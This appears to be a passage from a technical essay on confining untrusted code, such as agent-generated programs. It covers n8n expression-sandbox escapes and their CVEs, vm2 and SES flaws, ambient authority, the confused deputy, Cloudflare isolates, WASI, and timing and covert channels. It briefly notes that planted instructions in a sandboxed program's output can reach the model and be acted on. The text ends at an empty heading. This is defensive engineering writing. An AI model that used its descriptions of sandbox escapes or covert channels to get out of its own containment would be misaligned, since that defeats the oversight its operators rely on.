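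JFrog's *n8n Expression Node RCE* (January 2026) describes another escape. n8n's parser still accepted an outdated JavaScript feature, and an expression that used it could get past all the layers. JFrog also found gaps in the syntax-tree filter that n8n applied to Python programs. In SecurityWeek's *N8n Vulnerabilities Could Lead to Remote Code Execution*, JFrog's researchers attribute such failures to "subtle language features and runtime behaviors" that defeat even several layers of validation. The gaps in the Python filter support their view that the problem is not limited to JavaScript.

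n8n's *Security Advisory* reported "additional exploits" of expression evaluation following the December flaw, and GCVE's *n8n* (2026) uses the same phrase for the escapes that n8n patched in February. In one of the February escapes, an object belonging to Node.js passed through the redirecting layer unchanged.

The company Security Joes found another gap on 14 July while testing the February fix. The Hacker News compared n8n's source code before and after the repair and confirmed that the redirecting layer was deliberately written to skip one kind of syntax, so a name used there could still refer to a real Node.js object. Security Joes combined this with a second gap, in the property checks, to run commands on the server. Its researchers said that neither gap was sufficient alone and that neither was covered by tests. The layers did make the attack harder, since closing either gap would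 have stopped this escape.

A filter that rejected unfamiliar syntax might have prevented the January flaw but not the July one, because n8n's developers had explicitly listed the syntax involved in the latter as needing no rewriting.

Another flaw made public in July was in the rule the filter applied. GitLab's *n8n* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* (2026) describe how to bypass n8n's check on computed property names. n8n fixed this in version 2.30.1, but that version was still vulnerable to the escape that Security Joes found, which worked on version 2.30.4.

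In September, two more flaws let expressions tamper with the code meant to contain them. The first let an expression replace the function that performed the checks with its own (Lutra Security, *n8n*, 2026). It affected both the server and the preview in n8n's editor, where an expression saved by one user could run in another user's browser. The second, which Lutra Security lists separately, let an expression replace a built-in function that it shared with n8n. Because n8n later used that function when generating source code, an attacker could insert code into the program n8n generated.

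The table below lists the eight flaws. Their severity scores come from two versions of a standard 0-to-10 scale, so small differences between scores mean little. Lutra Security's *n8n before 2.32.1 Remote Code Execution via Expression Sandbox Escape* (2026) gives the identifier for the flaw that Security Joes reported.

| Identifier | Date | What failed | Repaired in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
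| CVE-2025-68613 | Published 19 December 2025 | Separation from the runtime | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | Reported 21 December 2025 | Coverage of the language | 2.4.0 | 9.4 |
| CVE-2026-1470 | Published 27 January 2026 | Coverage of the language | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | Published 25 February 2026 | Redirection of names | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | 9.4 |
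| CVE-2026-65591 | Published 22 July 2026 | Rule for computed names | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-72765 | Published 22 July 2026 | Redirection of names and property checks | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-86076 | Published 8 September 2026 | Protection of the checking function | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-86083 | Published 8 September 2026 | Protection of shared built-ins | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 | 7.7 |

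The scores are high because an escaped expression had all the authority of the n8n process. Security Joes warned that an attacker could obtain the key that encrypts n8n's stored credentials and then reach connected databases, internal services and cloud accounts. An expression that reads an email address needs none of this authority. In its advisories, n8n recommended running the software with restricted operating-system privileges and network access, which limits the damage without depending on the filter. It also recommended letting only fully trusted people edit workflows, which avoids the need to confine untrusted code but doesn't help a host that has to run it.

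### n8n's move to a separate isolate

n8n already had an alternative to the old engine when the July flaws became public. Corgea's *n8n*, a copy of the advisory on computed property names, lists switching to the newer engine as a temporary workaround. n8n made that engine the server's default in version 2.35.0, released on 11 August 2026, and in version 1.123.73 for users of the older 1.x series.

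The newer engine evaluates expressions in a separate isolate of V8, the JavaScript engine that Node.js uses. n8n's *Expression engine* lists default limits of five seconds per evaluation and 128 MiB of memory per sandbox. n8n has deprecated the old engine, which it says runs expressions "without isolation", and plans to remove it. It had already made a similar change to the Code step, which runs longer programs. From version 2.0, these programs ran by default in what n8n calls "isolated environments with limited access".

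n8n kept the filter as a second layer. The documentation for the newer engine shows the syntax-tree checks attached to it, and n8n describes running without them as suitable for development and testing. What changed is the consequence of a gap. An expression that got past the filter in the old engine could take over the server's process. In the newer engine it should gain only the freedom to run any code inside the isolate, and it needs another flaw to get out. Such flaws do occur, and in July n8n repaired one in the newer engine that let an expression disrupt the server, as GitLab reports.

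The September flaws allow only a limited comparison of the two engines. Tampering with the shared built-in function did not affect the newer engine. Lutra Security does not say whether the newer engine was also unaffected by the flaw that let an expression replace the checking function, but that engine uses the same check. Neither entry reports an escape from the isolate.

The new default covers only the server. The editor, which evaluates expressions in the user's browser to preview their results, still uses the old engine unless an administrator changes the setting. Since version 2.41.0, n8n has offered and strongly recommended an alternative for the editor that isolates expressions from the rest of the page by running them in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly.

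n8n has also added an optional evaluator that uses no sandbox. It handles only expressions built from a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values, and passes everything else to the configured engine. This is an allowlist, and its safety depends on n8n having implemented those few operations correctly. If n8n has left out a harmless operation, the expression still works, because it runs in the sandbox instead. The evaluator is off by default, and n8n provides a test mode that evaluates a sample of simple expressions both ways and reports any differences.

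### Node's `vm` module and vm2

n8n's setting for the newer engine is `vm`, but the isolate is not the same thing as the `vm` module that comes with Node.js. Node's module runs code with its own global object, which makes it look like a ready-made sandbox. Node's documentation warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and adds: "Do not use it to run untrusted code." The code still runs in the host's process and on the same instance of the engine, so a single object from the host can give it a path to the host's authority.

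Patrik Simek's open-source library vm2 tried to turn this arrangement into a secure sandbox. It relies mainly on wrapping objects at run time rather than filtering the program's text. When an object crosses between the host and the sandboxed program, vm2 gives the receiving side a stand-in that controls access to the original. This solves one problem with n8n's filter, because the wrapper receives the actual property name when the property is used, however the program produced that name.

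But vm2 must also wrap every object that passes between the host and the sandboxed program. Some of these crossings are easy to foresee, such as the arguments and results of a function that the host provides. Others happen inside the JavaScript engine, which may pass an object across during an operation that doesn't look like an exchange. If an object arrives unwrapped, the program may be able to follow its references to the host's own objects.

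Simek announced the end of vm2 in mid-2023, shortly after the discovery of a critical flaw that the project did not fix. According to heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, Simek said that the growing complexity of Node.js had become unmanageable and recommended isolated-vm instead, a library that runs code in separate V8 isolates. In late October 2025, Simek revived vm2 with version 3.10 without giving a reason.

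More critical escapes followed. Early in 2026, researchers reported that vm2 filtered the functions a program passed to one version of a built-in operation but not those passed to another version. Version 3.10.2 added the missing filtering, and version 3.10.3 came out soon afterwards with more fixes intended to prevent escapes.

In June, OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, published an escape from vm2 that depends on a newer feature of the JavaScript engine. On runtimes with this feature, an object from the host could reach code the attacker controlled, despite vm2's protections. Version 3.11.4 fixed this. Both this flaw and the one from early 2026 have a severity of 9.8.

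Upgrading the JavaScript engine can undermine both wrappers and filters, as the June flaw illustrates. An operator could open a new escape route in an unchanged copy of vm2 by upgrading Node.js. The maintainers therefore have to foresee every route in the present language and keep up with each feature that the engine's developers add, although those developers have no duty to preserve vm2's assumptions. A formal proof has a similar limit. The ADsafe proof covers particular code and a particular model of JavaScript, and would need rechecking if either changed.

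### How far the cases generalise

In all of these cases, untrusted code ran in the same environment or process as objects with far more authority than the code needed, so the defence had to intercept every route to those objects. When researchers found an open route, the maintainers usually closed it and left the objects in place. Such a repair can achieve very little, as when Pillar bypassed n8n's December fix within a day.

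Facebook's applications moved into frames and n8n's server moved expressions into an isolate, so both came to rely on a boundary that the browser or engine enforces. Simek recommended the same kind of boundary before returning to vm2, which is still being used and repaired. Google removed its sandbox without replacing it. ADsafe is the main evidence that a filter can be made sound. It combined a restricted language with a small library whose code the researchers could verify. The other sandboxes had no comparable proof for their deployed code.

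These cases cannot provide a failure rate because they include only published flaws. They leave out filters that nobody has broken and filters that attackers have broken in secret. The sources here also do not report how many similar filters are in use or how many attacks they have stopped.

The number of flaws found also depends on how closely researchers look. Pillar contacted n8n two days after the first flaw became public, and Security Joes found its escape by examining an earlier fix. Researchers have reason to keep examining n8n because it is widely used and stores valuable credentials, so some of its eight flaws may reflect close scrutiny more than unusually poor code. For the same reason, we cannot tell from n8n's record how much safer its newer engine, the isolate, is. The old engine was the default for years, while the isolate has been the default only since August 2026.

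The causes of the flaws are better evidence than their number. Over more than fifteen years, different teams working on different products missed escape routes in the same language, and several had combined multiple kinds of check. An agent host that accepts most of JavaScript or Python and runs it inside its own process faces the same task. These flaws are much weaker evidence about a host that accepts only a few fixed operations, as n8n's optional evaluator does, or one that keeps powerful objects out of the program's environment altogether.

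## Removing ambient authority

Most programs take their powers from their environment, so to keep powerful objects out of it, a host has to change how programs get those powers.

### Names and references

A program uses ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation for a permitted action to succeed. A name here is any reference that carries no permission itself, such as a file path or a web address. When a program tries to open `report.txt`, the operating system decides whether to allow it based on facts about the whole program, usually which user started it. The program doesn't present any permission specific to that file.

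ambient-authority's *Ambient Authority*, the documentation of a small library for the Rust language, gives a broader definition. It covers anything a program can do to interact with the outside world that no handle represents, a handle being a reference to a particular resource. Reading the clock counts under this definition, although the program names no object.

A capability is a reference that also serves as permission. A program that holds a reference to an open file can use the file, and a program without one cannot create it by writing the right text. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro reject the common belief that capabilities are formally equivalent to access control lists, which record who may use each resource. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that access control and object capabilities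 are fundamentally different. The difference matters most when one program acts for two parties.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff changed the compiler to record which language features people used. It wrote these statistics to STAT, a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write files in its own directory.
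3. SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing information.
4. A user ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

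Hardy considered having the compiler check the names it received and found no rule that worked. Refusing files in other directories would have removed a useful feature. Refusing everything in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and the programmers had written the compiler's output code before the name SYSX existed. Refusing BILL would have protected only one of several sensitive files. A denylist in the compiler would have needed updating whenever somebody added a file.

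According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which to use. The name determined which file to open, and a separate mechanism determined whether the compiler could open it. The operating system therefore applied a permission meant for writing statistics to a file the user had named. The output code had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

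Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and resources other than files also needed protection. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to include fourteen logical operators.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a direct reference to STAT, and the user would pass it a reference to the debugging output file. Each reference both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL would have no such reference to pass. Habitat Chronicles (2017) gives Hardy's summary of the principle as "don't separate designation from authority".

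Unix systems can already work this way. In UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file. A process cannot gain access to another file by guessing a number.

The compiler could still write to the wrong file if a bug made it mix up two references it holds. Passing references also does not prevent this attack if the compiler keeps its licence and continues to open files by name, so the host must take away that ambient authority as well.

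### A compartment without the host's powers

Endo's *SES* documents a JavaScript library that creates compartments inside an ordinary JavaScript engine. A compartment's global object contains the language's own built-ins, such as `Array` and `JSON`, but none of the globals that the host environment normally adds, such as `fetch` and `process`. Code in a compartment can load a module only if the host has supplied that module or a way to find it. The five-line program that adds up prices would therefore lose access to files, the network and other programs on the machine.

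It would also lose `console`, so the host has to supply a way to print:

```js
lockdown();
const box = new Compartment({
  globals: { console: harden({ log: record }) },
  __options__: true,
});
box.evaluate(program);
```

Here `record` is the host's function for collecting output. Calling `lockdown` freezes the built-in objects that compartments share, and `harden` freezes the object that the host passes in.

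The compartment keeps `eval` and `Function`, which a filter would have to forbid or control. Code created with them runs with the same global object as the program that created it, so it has no additional powers.

### An isolate without a network

On Cloudflare's platform, a program is called a Worker. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* describes how one Worker can create another from source text at run time and run it in a separate isolate. The isolate shares no objects with its host, so the host cannot pass it ordinary references and supplies bindings instead. A binding looks like a local object to the program, but calling one of its methods sends a request to code outside the isolate.

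If the host omits the `globalOutbound` setting, the new Worker isolate inherits its parent's network access, which usually includes the whole public internet. If the host sets it to `null`, every call to `fetch` and `connect` fails. If a developer forgets this line, the program keeps its ambient authority, and the developer may not notice because the program runs normally.

The host lists the bindings in a second setting, `env`. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta) gives the example of a chat room binding whose three methods read recent messages, subscribe to new ones and post a message. To summarise what Alice has written, the agent's program requests the last thousand messages and returns only hers. The program can't reach any service except the chat room.

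Isolates start within milliseconds and each needs only a few megabytes, so a host can create a new one for each program. However, Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare therefore adds a second sandbox around the isolates and installs V8's security fixes within hours. It also uses a filter that scans code for malicious patterns.

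### A WebAssembly module and its imports

A WebAssembly module can compute and use its own memory, but it has no direct access to the operating system. Wasmtime is a program that runs such modules, and its *Security* documentation explains that all their contact with the outside goes through imports and exports. A module declares the functions it needs, and the host must supply them all before the module can run. A module with no imports can only work on the data it receives and return a result. McCann's gate for workflow steps relied on this property.

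Most useful modules need more, and WASI is a set of standard interfaces for supplying it. WASI's *Security* describes how three versions grant access:

- In P1, a module imports general functions for reading and writing, but they work only on resources that the runtime hands over at startup, chiefly open files and directories.
- In P2, files, the network, environment variables, clocks and random numbers are separate imports. Anyone can inspect the compiled program to find out which of them it requires.
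- In P3, the host still decides whether a program has network access, but code inside the program no longer passes a network handle with every call.

The change in P3 makes programs simpler to write, but it also lets every function in a program with network access use the network without receiving a handle. Similarly, any library that the agent's program loads in a compartment can use whatever the host put in the global object. Authority can therefore be ambient inside a program or compartment even when there is none at its outer boundary, so a claim that code has no ambient authority is incomplete unless it specifies the boundary.

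Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* classifies a program's use of a WASI resource without the capability for it as a vulnerability. It excludes cases where a program computes a wrong value but stays inside the sandbox.

### Removing a power and blocking the words for it

A pattern filter leaves objects such as `process` in the environment and tries to block code that names them. If a program constructs the name in a way the filter doesn't recognise, it gets the real object. This fails in a compartment without `process`, because there is no object to reach however the program constructs the name. Agrawal (2026), in *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?*, compares a denylist to giving someone a master key and a list of ten thousand rooms to avoid, instead of keys to the three rooms they need. Agrawal says that a sandbox built the second way has "nothing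 to intercept."

The argument for removing ambient authority is an induction on the program's steps. According to Endo, a program can obtain a capability only as an argument, as a return value, from the global object or from a module. Suppose that no object the program can reach when it starts gives access to the network, directly or through other objects, and that the host later passes in nothing that does. At each step, the program can then gain only objects that it creates from what it has or receives from objects it can already reach. If it has no network access after *n* steps, it has none after *n* + 1, so it never gets any.

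This conclusion holds for every program. It doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem because it depends on knowing what the objects in *H*₀ do, not on predicting what a program will do. These objects are the same for every program the host runs. Reviewing their code may still be hard, but the amount of code is fixed and an attacker can't add to it.

The argument requires a language in which programs can't forge references and an engine that implements the language correctly. It also requires a complete account of *H*₀, and many attempts to remove ambient authority fail because their account is incomplete. Deleting a name doesn't remove a power that code can still reach by another path, as happened in n8n's old engine.

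A program can still have a function after losing the authority to use it. For example, a Dynamic Worker with no network access still has a function called `fetch`, but every call to it fails. Cloudflare calls this blocking, and it works however the program is written.

If the host leaves out a power, the mistake usually shows up as an error in a harmless program that needs it, as with an allowlist. The default in Dynamic Workers is an exception, because an omission there grants the power.

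### What an empty environment still allows

A program with no outside powers still uses the processor and memory. Endo does not claim that SES limits either, and a program in a compartment can run forever or allocate as much memory as the process can get. *docs(ses): document Compartment availability and OOM limits* (kriskowal, 2026), a proposed addition to the documentation, explains why compartments cannot solve this. All compartments in one JavaScript environment share a single thread, so an endless loop in one stops the others and the host.

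By exhausting memory, a guest can stop the host and also damage data it has no access to. An allocation may fail while another compartment's code is halfway through an update, leaving that code's data inconsistent. As a remedy, kriskowal recommends running a suspect program in a separate worker or process, which the host can terminate.

Cloudflare lets the host limit a Dynamic Worker's resources, and its library for agent-written code stops each run after 30 seconds by default. Some WebAssembly runtimes, including Wasmtime, can stop a program after a set number of instructions. Unlike a time limit, an instruction limit doesn't depend on how busy the machine is.

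The program's output still returns to the model, so a program that reads a message containing planted instructions can pass them on. The model may then act on them with powers the program lacks.

Even displaying the output can be dangerous. According to Wasmtime's documentation, text printed to a terminal can contain control sequences, and some terminals respond to these by writing files or executing commands. Wasmtime now converts such sequences to harmless text before they reach a terminal. The host needs to take similar care when it sends the output elsewhere, such as to a web page or a database.

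Finally, the host may give the program more objects while it runs. Endo's claims for SES apply to the program's initial state, and the host is responsible for keeping them true when it adds objects. An object that seems minor, such as a shared collection, can let two programs communicate even though neither has network access.

### Clocks and random numbers

Compartments disable `Math.random`, `Date.now` and the ways of creating a date that reveal the current time, even though reading a clock or generating a random number changes nothing outside the program. WASI P2 likewise makes clocks and randomness separate imports.

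A clock lets a program learn things that no function returns. Suppose a program may call a function that checks an eight-letter password by comparing one letter at a time and stopping at the first mistake. Without a clock, the program learns only that a guess was wrong, and it may have to try all 26⁸ combinations, about 209 billion. With a sufficiently precise clock, it can see which guesses take longer to fail and so work out the password one letter at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses.

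Clocks also help programs exploit Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a program infer the contents of memory it cannot read. The Endo project advises hosts to run any program that needs a precise timer in its own process, and to do little else in that process. A separate process is a coarser boundary than a compartment, but it keeps other programs' data out of that program's memory.

Taking away a program's clock stops it from receiving information through Lampson's covert channels, but not from sending it. The program cannot measure how long other programs take, but it can still vary its own running time. Any outside observer with a clock can read that signal, including the service that the program calls through a binding.

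Two programs that share a random number generator can use it to exchange bits. `Math.random` computes each number from a hidden state and then changes that state. A program that has worked out the state can predict the next number. If it gets a different number, another program has drawn one in the meantime. Endo therefore treats a shared generator as equivalent to memory that both programs can read and write.

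A host can often provide what a task needs without providing the channel. If a report must carry today's date, the host can pass it in as a fixed value, which the program can't use to measure how long anything takes. Documentation from Agoric, a company that relies on SES, shows how to give a compartment its own random number generator with a seed the host chooses. The program's random numbers then carry no information about other programs, and the host can reproduce the run by using the same seed.

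Ensuring that no other object reintroduces a clock is harder. kriskowal points out that a program that can start any asynchronous exchange, such as a request to another process, can use the delay before the reply to measure the passage of time. The chat room binding in Cloudflare's example may provide a clock more directly, because each message includes a time. If the server stamps messages as they arrive, a program can post one, read it back and learn the time. To keep time from a program, the host therefore has to examine every object it gives the program, including those that have nothing to do with time. Operators who aren't protecting secrets from timing attacks may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the effort.

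### The objection that useful agents need powers

An agent with no access to outside resources is safe but not very useful. According to Endo, programs in an empty compartment are useful only "as glorified calculators". An agent that handles email or fixes software needs files, a network and credentials, so one can object that removing ambient authority only replaces the problem of deciding what to forbid with the problem of deciding what to grant.

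Someone still has to decide what to grant the program, but this decision is easier to get right because it depends only on what the task requires. The grants are also explicit, so another person can review them before the program runs.

This is hard to apply to existing software because most JavaScript libraries take their powers from global objects such as `fetch` or from modules, and they fail when these are missing. Endo describes a tool called LavaMoat that examines a library's code, works out which powers it appears to need and generates a policy for a person to review. An agent's own code is less of a problem, since the model writes it afresh and the host can describe the available functions in the prompt.

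A task also rarely needs a power in its most general form. If a program needs to read a chat log, giving it `fetch` would let it contact any address on the network. It would also bring back the separation between naming and authority that Hardy warned against, because the program names an address in text and the function supplies the authority to contact it. Varda and colleagues recommend a purpose-built interface instead. They consider filtering the program's web requests hard, because the filter must fully interpret every request to decide whether to allow it.

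A program usually doesn't need to see the credentials its requests depend on. Cloudflare's *Egress control* shows how a host can route a program's requests through a gateway that adds an access token. The program never sees the token, so it cannot leak it.

But the program can still use the token through the gateway. In Cloudflare's example, the gateway attaches the token to every request for a certain domain, regardless of what the request does. The gateway supplies the permission for a request the program chose, as the compiler did for the user at Tymshare. If the task only requires reading data but the token also permits deletion, the program can delete data. A binding that offers only a read function avoids this. Cloudflare calls blocking the internet and providing bindings "the most secure way to design your sandbox".

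Some tasks need more than a short list of functions. Agrawal built an application in which a model writes code for animated videos, and each request involves copying a code repository, installing packages, running a server and giving the user a link to it. An isolate has no file system and cannot start other programs, so Agrawal gave each user a container, which is a separate Linux environment. Coding agents that work through a shell have similar needs. Programs in such a container have ambient authority over everything inside it, so the operator can remove powers only by choosing which files, credentials and network connections to make available to the container.

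## Freezing the shared built-in objects

A program in an empty compartment has no access to files or the network, but it shares a realm with its host, meaning one complete set of JavaScript's built-in objects. Every array or function the program creates inherits from a prototype that the host's code also uses. Unless the host freezes these objects, the program can change how the host behaves by modifying them.

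### How a changed array method reaches the host

The guest program below needs no global names. It creates an array, follows the `__proto__` property to the array's prototype and replaces the `map` method there.

```js
// The guest
[].__proto__.map = () => [];

// The host, some time later
const doubled = [12, 8, 5].map((price) => price * 2);
```

The host should get `[24, 16, 10]`, but it gets an empty array. The guest never had a reference to the host's array, only to the prototype that the two arrays share.

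Guest code can replace a method on a prototype it shares with the host, which programmers call prototype pollution. A broken method is easy to notice, but a replacement could do the usual work and also keep a copy of each array, letting the guest read data that the host never gave it. Two guests could also exchange messages by storing values on a prototype that both can reach.

This kind of damage can happen without a guest program. GitLab's *GHSA-xwx6-jjhv-84p8* (2026) describes a flaw in an n8n step that sets the fields of a record. A user could choose a field name that made n8n corrupt a shared built-in in its main process. n8n used that built-in when authenticating requests, so every authenticated request failed until somebody restarted the process.

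Every function inherits from a prototype whose `constructor` property is normally a built-in that turns text into code. That code runs with the realm's original global object, which still holds the host's `process` and `fetch`. A guest that can reach this built-in therefore has the host's powers, even if its own global object is empty.

Hardened JavaScript, the language mode that SES implements, lets all programs share one set of intrinsics and stops any of them from changing it. If the host instead gave each program its own copy in a separate realm, programs could misidentify each other's data. For example, `value instanceof Array` is false for an array from another realm, because each realm has a different `Array`.

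### Lockdown, compartments and `harden`

SES is a shim, a library that adds a proposed language feature to engines that lack it. A host sets it up in four steps:

1. The host makes any changes it wants to the built-ins, such as adding a new standard method to an old engine. Warner (2019), in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security*, calls the code that does this "vetted shims", because the host lets it alter objects that everyone shares and trusts it not to corrupt them.
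2. The host calls `lockdown`, which freezes the intrinsics that every program can reach, including the prototypes of arrays, functions and ordinary objects. Nobody can add, remove or change a property of a frozen object. `lockdown` also tames several built-ins, replacing or removing the parts that would give a guest too much power or information.
3. The host creates a compartment for each guest.
4. The host calls `harden` on every object it gives to a guest.

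After the second step, the guest's attempt to replace `map` fails with an error, and the host's array method keeps working. The table lists some of the built-ins that `lockdown` tames, using Endo's descriptions.

| Built-in | In ordinary JavaScript | After `lockdown` |
|---|---|---|
| The `constructor` of the function prototype | Turns text into code that runs with the original global object | Only throws an error |
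| Error objects | In V8, carry a record of the calls that led to the error, which may reveal where files are on the host's disk | Hide the record from programs, although `console` can still print it |
| Regular expressions | Have an outdated `compile` method that alters an existing expression | Lack this method |
| Locale methods such as `localeCompare` | Follow the host's language settings | Use a generic version |

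SES hides the record of calls in V8 and in Firefox's engine, but it can't in Safari's engine, JavaScriptCore.

All compartments in a realm share `JSON`, `Array` and most other intrinsics, but each has its own global object, `eval` and `Function`. If the host passes a function into a compartment, code inside can't use it to reach the host's global object, because the constructor on the shared prototype only throws errors. The test `f instanceof Function` still works in every compartment.

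A compartment's global object is changeable at first. This is harmless if all the code in the compartment comes from one party. To run programs from two parties in the same compartment, a host has to freeze the global object beforehand. According to Endo, the two programs then start with no changeable object in common and no way to communicate.

The last step needs `harden` because JavaScript's own `Object.freeze` freezes only a single object and leaves the objects inside it changeable. For an object *x*, `harden` freezes the smallest set *S* such that

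- *x* is in *S*;
- if an object is in *S*, then so are its prototype and every object that its properties hold.

A guest that receives a hardened object can read its properties and call its methods, but it can't replace a method with its own version to spy on another guest that holds the same object.

### What `lockdown` and `harden` leave alone

Calling `lockdown` does not confine code by itself. It leaves `process`, `fetch` and all other powerful objects in the starting global scope, and any code that the host evaluates there can use them. The host therefore needs a compartment to withhold those objects, as well as freezing to protect the shared built-in objects from tampering.

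Code that runs in the realm before `lockdown` can change the intrinsics or keep references to powerful objects, so all of it is part of Endo's trusted base. Calling `lockdown` after loading an untrusted library therefore gives the host little protection against that library.

`harden` also leaves a method's private state changeable. Suppose that a host limits how much a guest may spend:

```js
let spent = 0;
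const budget = harden({
  spend(amount) {
    spent += amount;
    return spent;
  },
});
```

The guest can't replace `spend`, but each call changes `spent`, which is a variable, not a property. The host needs this because a spending limit requires a running total. But if the host gives the same `budget` to two guests, one can signal to the other by spending chosen amounts. Collections such as `Map` and `Set` have the same weakness because their entries aren't properties, so `harden` doesn't freeze them.

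The host also has to be careful with objects it receives. A guest may pass in an object that looks like an array but has methods the guest wrote. Warner recommends copying its contents into a real array before calling any methods. Even reading a property of a guest's object can run the guest's code, which may throw an error or call back into the host while the host's data is only partly updated. Endo recommends using promises to postpone the interaction until the host has finished its current work.

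### From Caja to the Realms shim

SES grew out of Caja, a Google project for running outside developers' code safely in web pages. Caja at first translated each program into a restricted form, much as Facebook did with FBJS. In 2009, a new version of the JavaScript standard added `Object.freeze` and a stricter mode. Caja's developers used them to build an early form of SES that relied more on the JavaScript engine. The current version of SES adds compartments and allows newer language features. The Endo project describes its framework as built on Caja's legacy.

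A design that came between Caja and the present SES failed. *Frozen Realms*, by Miller, Paradis and colleagues, proposed lightweight environments that share one unchangeable realm. Agoric's 2019 version of SES created that realm with a library called the Realms shim and froze its intrinsics. The host stayed in the original realm, which was not frozen and whose objects still led to the original global object. Any exchange between the two realms could therefore give the guest an object it could use to escape.

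Several researchers found ways to do so. Warner (2019), in *Realms-shim Security Updates*, reported four critical flaws that Agoric had repaired by 2 October. Two more reports arrived within a week, one describing an attack that worked only in Microsoft's Edge browser because of a bug in its JavaScript engine. Agoric repaired both flaws, but researchers then reported further escapes, and Agoric retired the library without fixing those.

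Warner concluded that "mutable primordials in general are really hard to secure" (primordials are another name for intrinsics). In the old design, the host could safely exchange only simple values such as text and numbers with a guest. To pass objects, it needed a layer of wrappers with the same difficulties as vm2's. Agoric and its partners decided that most of their uses did not require several realms, so they chose to run everything in one realm and freeze it. A guest could then hold any of the shared intrinsics without being able to do damage with them.

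### Figma's change of engine

Figma, which makes a browser-based design tool, used the Realms shim to confine plugins by outside developers. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) describes how the company responded to the flaws. It stopped approving new plugins on 14 September, the day the first flaw became public. Two days later it began work on a replacement that it had planned as a backup, and it released the replacement on 25 September. Figma then audited the published plugins and found no evidence that any had exploited the flaws.

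The replacement ran plugins in QuickJS compiled to WebAssembly, the arrangement n8n now recommends for its editor. Figma attributed the flaws to the Realms shim confusing objects inside the sandbox with objects outside it, which was possible because the same engine ran the code on both sides. QuickJS represents objects so differently from the browser's engine that the two kinds can't be confused.

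Figma gave up some advantages of the Realms shim to get this. Plugins had run as fast as any other JavaScript in the browser, and developers could inspect them with the browser's debugging tools. Figma described the new arrangement as "somewhat slower for certain plugins, but intrinsically more secure". It left open a return to a Realms-based design once the technology matured.

Agoric and Figma addressed the same weakness differently. Agoric made the shared built-ins safe to give to a guest, so host and guest can exchange objects directly. Figma ran the guest in a second engine, so Figma's safety no longer depends on freezing every shared built-in, but the host has to translate whatever crosses the boundary.

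### Current users and security reviews

Agoric uses Hardened JavaScript to confine smart contracts, which are programs that manage assets on a blockchain. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it for plugins and, through LavaMoat, for the third-party libraries in its browser extension. These third-party libraries are a particularly demanding case because they have to work closely with the wallet's code and would be awkward to move into separate processes. The company Moddable uses Hardened JavaScript for programs on embedded devices.

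Endo reports two reviews of SES from 2021. In June, three engineers from an outside firm spent four weeks looking for vulnerabilities and found none the project didn't already know about. Their work led to one code change, which disabled a Node.js module known to interfere with SES. A bug hunt led by MetaMask in July found no critical flaws. Endo adds that formal verification work on Agoric's kernel found the object-capability model to be sound. This supports the model but doesn't rule out mistakes in the code that implements it.

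### The pattern filter inside SES

*Disclosure of Hardened JavaScript shim (ses) vulnerability CVE-2023-39532* (Kowal, 2023) credits Ricardo Vieitez Parra, a member of the SES community, with finding such a mistake in 2023. A guest could use the host's dynamic import, the language feature that loads a module while a program runs.

Dynamic import is difficult for a shim because it is syntax. A host can leave `fetch` out of a compartment because `fetch` is an object, but `import` works without any entry in the global object. SES therefore searches the source text for import expressions and refuses to run a program that seems to contain one. This search is a pattern filter, although SES is meant to avoid depending on such filters. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-39532 ses* reproduces the fix for a flaw in this search. Apart from new tests, the fix changes a single regular expression, which had failed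 to recognise one way of writing an import.

A guest could exploit the flaw even from a compartment to which the host had given nothing. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-39532 Detail*, the guest could run arbitrary code in Node.js. On a web page, a well-configured content security policy, which restricts where the page may load code from, would probably have prevented this. The maintainers fixed all six affected version series and contacted known production users in the week before they published the flaw.

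The same search also rejects harmless programs. SES does not run a program if a comment contains text that resembles an import, so Endo supplies a tool that rewrites comments in source code.

SES had another gap on web pages. *CVE-2025-32792* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes how guest code could access variables that the page's scripts had declared at their top level with `let`, `const` or `class`. JavaScript does not store these variables on the global object, so giving the guest a different global object did not hide them. Version 1.12.0 fixed this.

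The guest did not change a frozen intrinsic in either case. The argument for removing ambient authority assumes that a program gains powers only through references to objects, and both flaws came from JavaScript features that break this assumption. A shim has to find and block each such feature separately, and keep doing so as the language changes. Endo's trusted base, for example, includes an engine that conforms to the 2021 standard and has no extra syntax that reveals a changeable object.

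### Unfrozen built-ins in n8n

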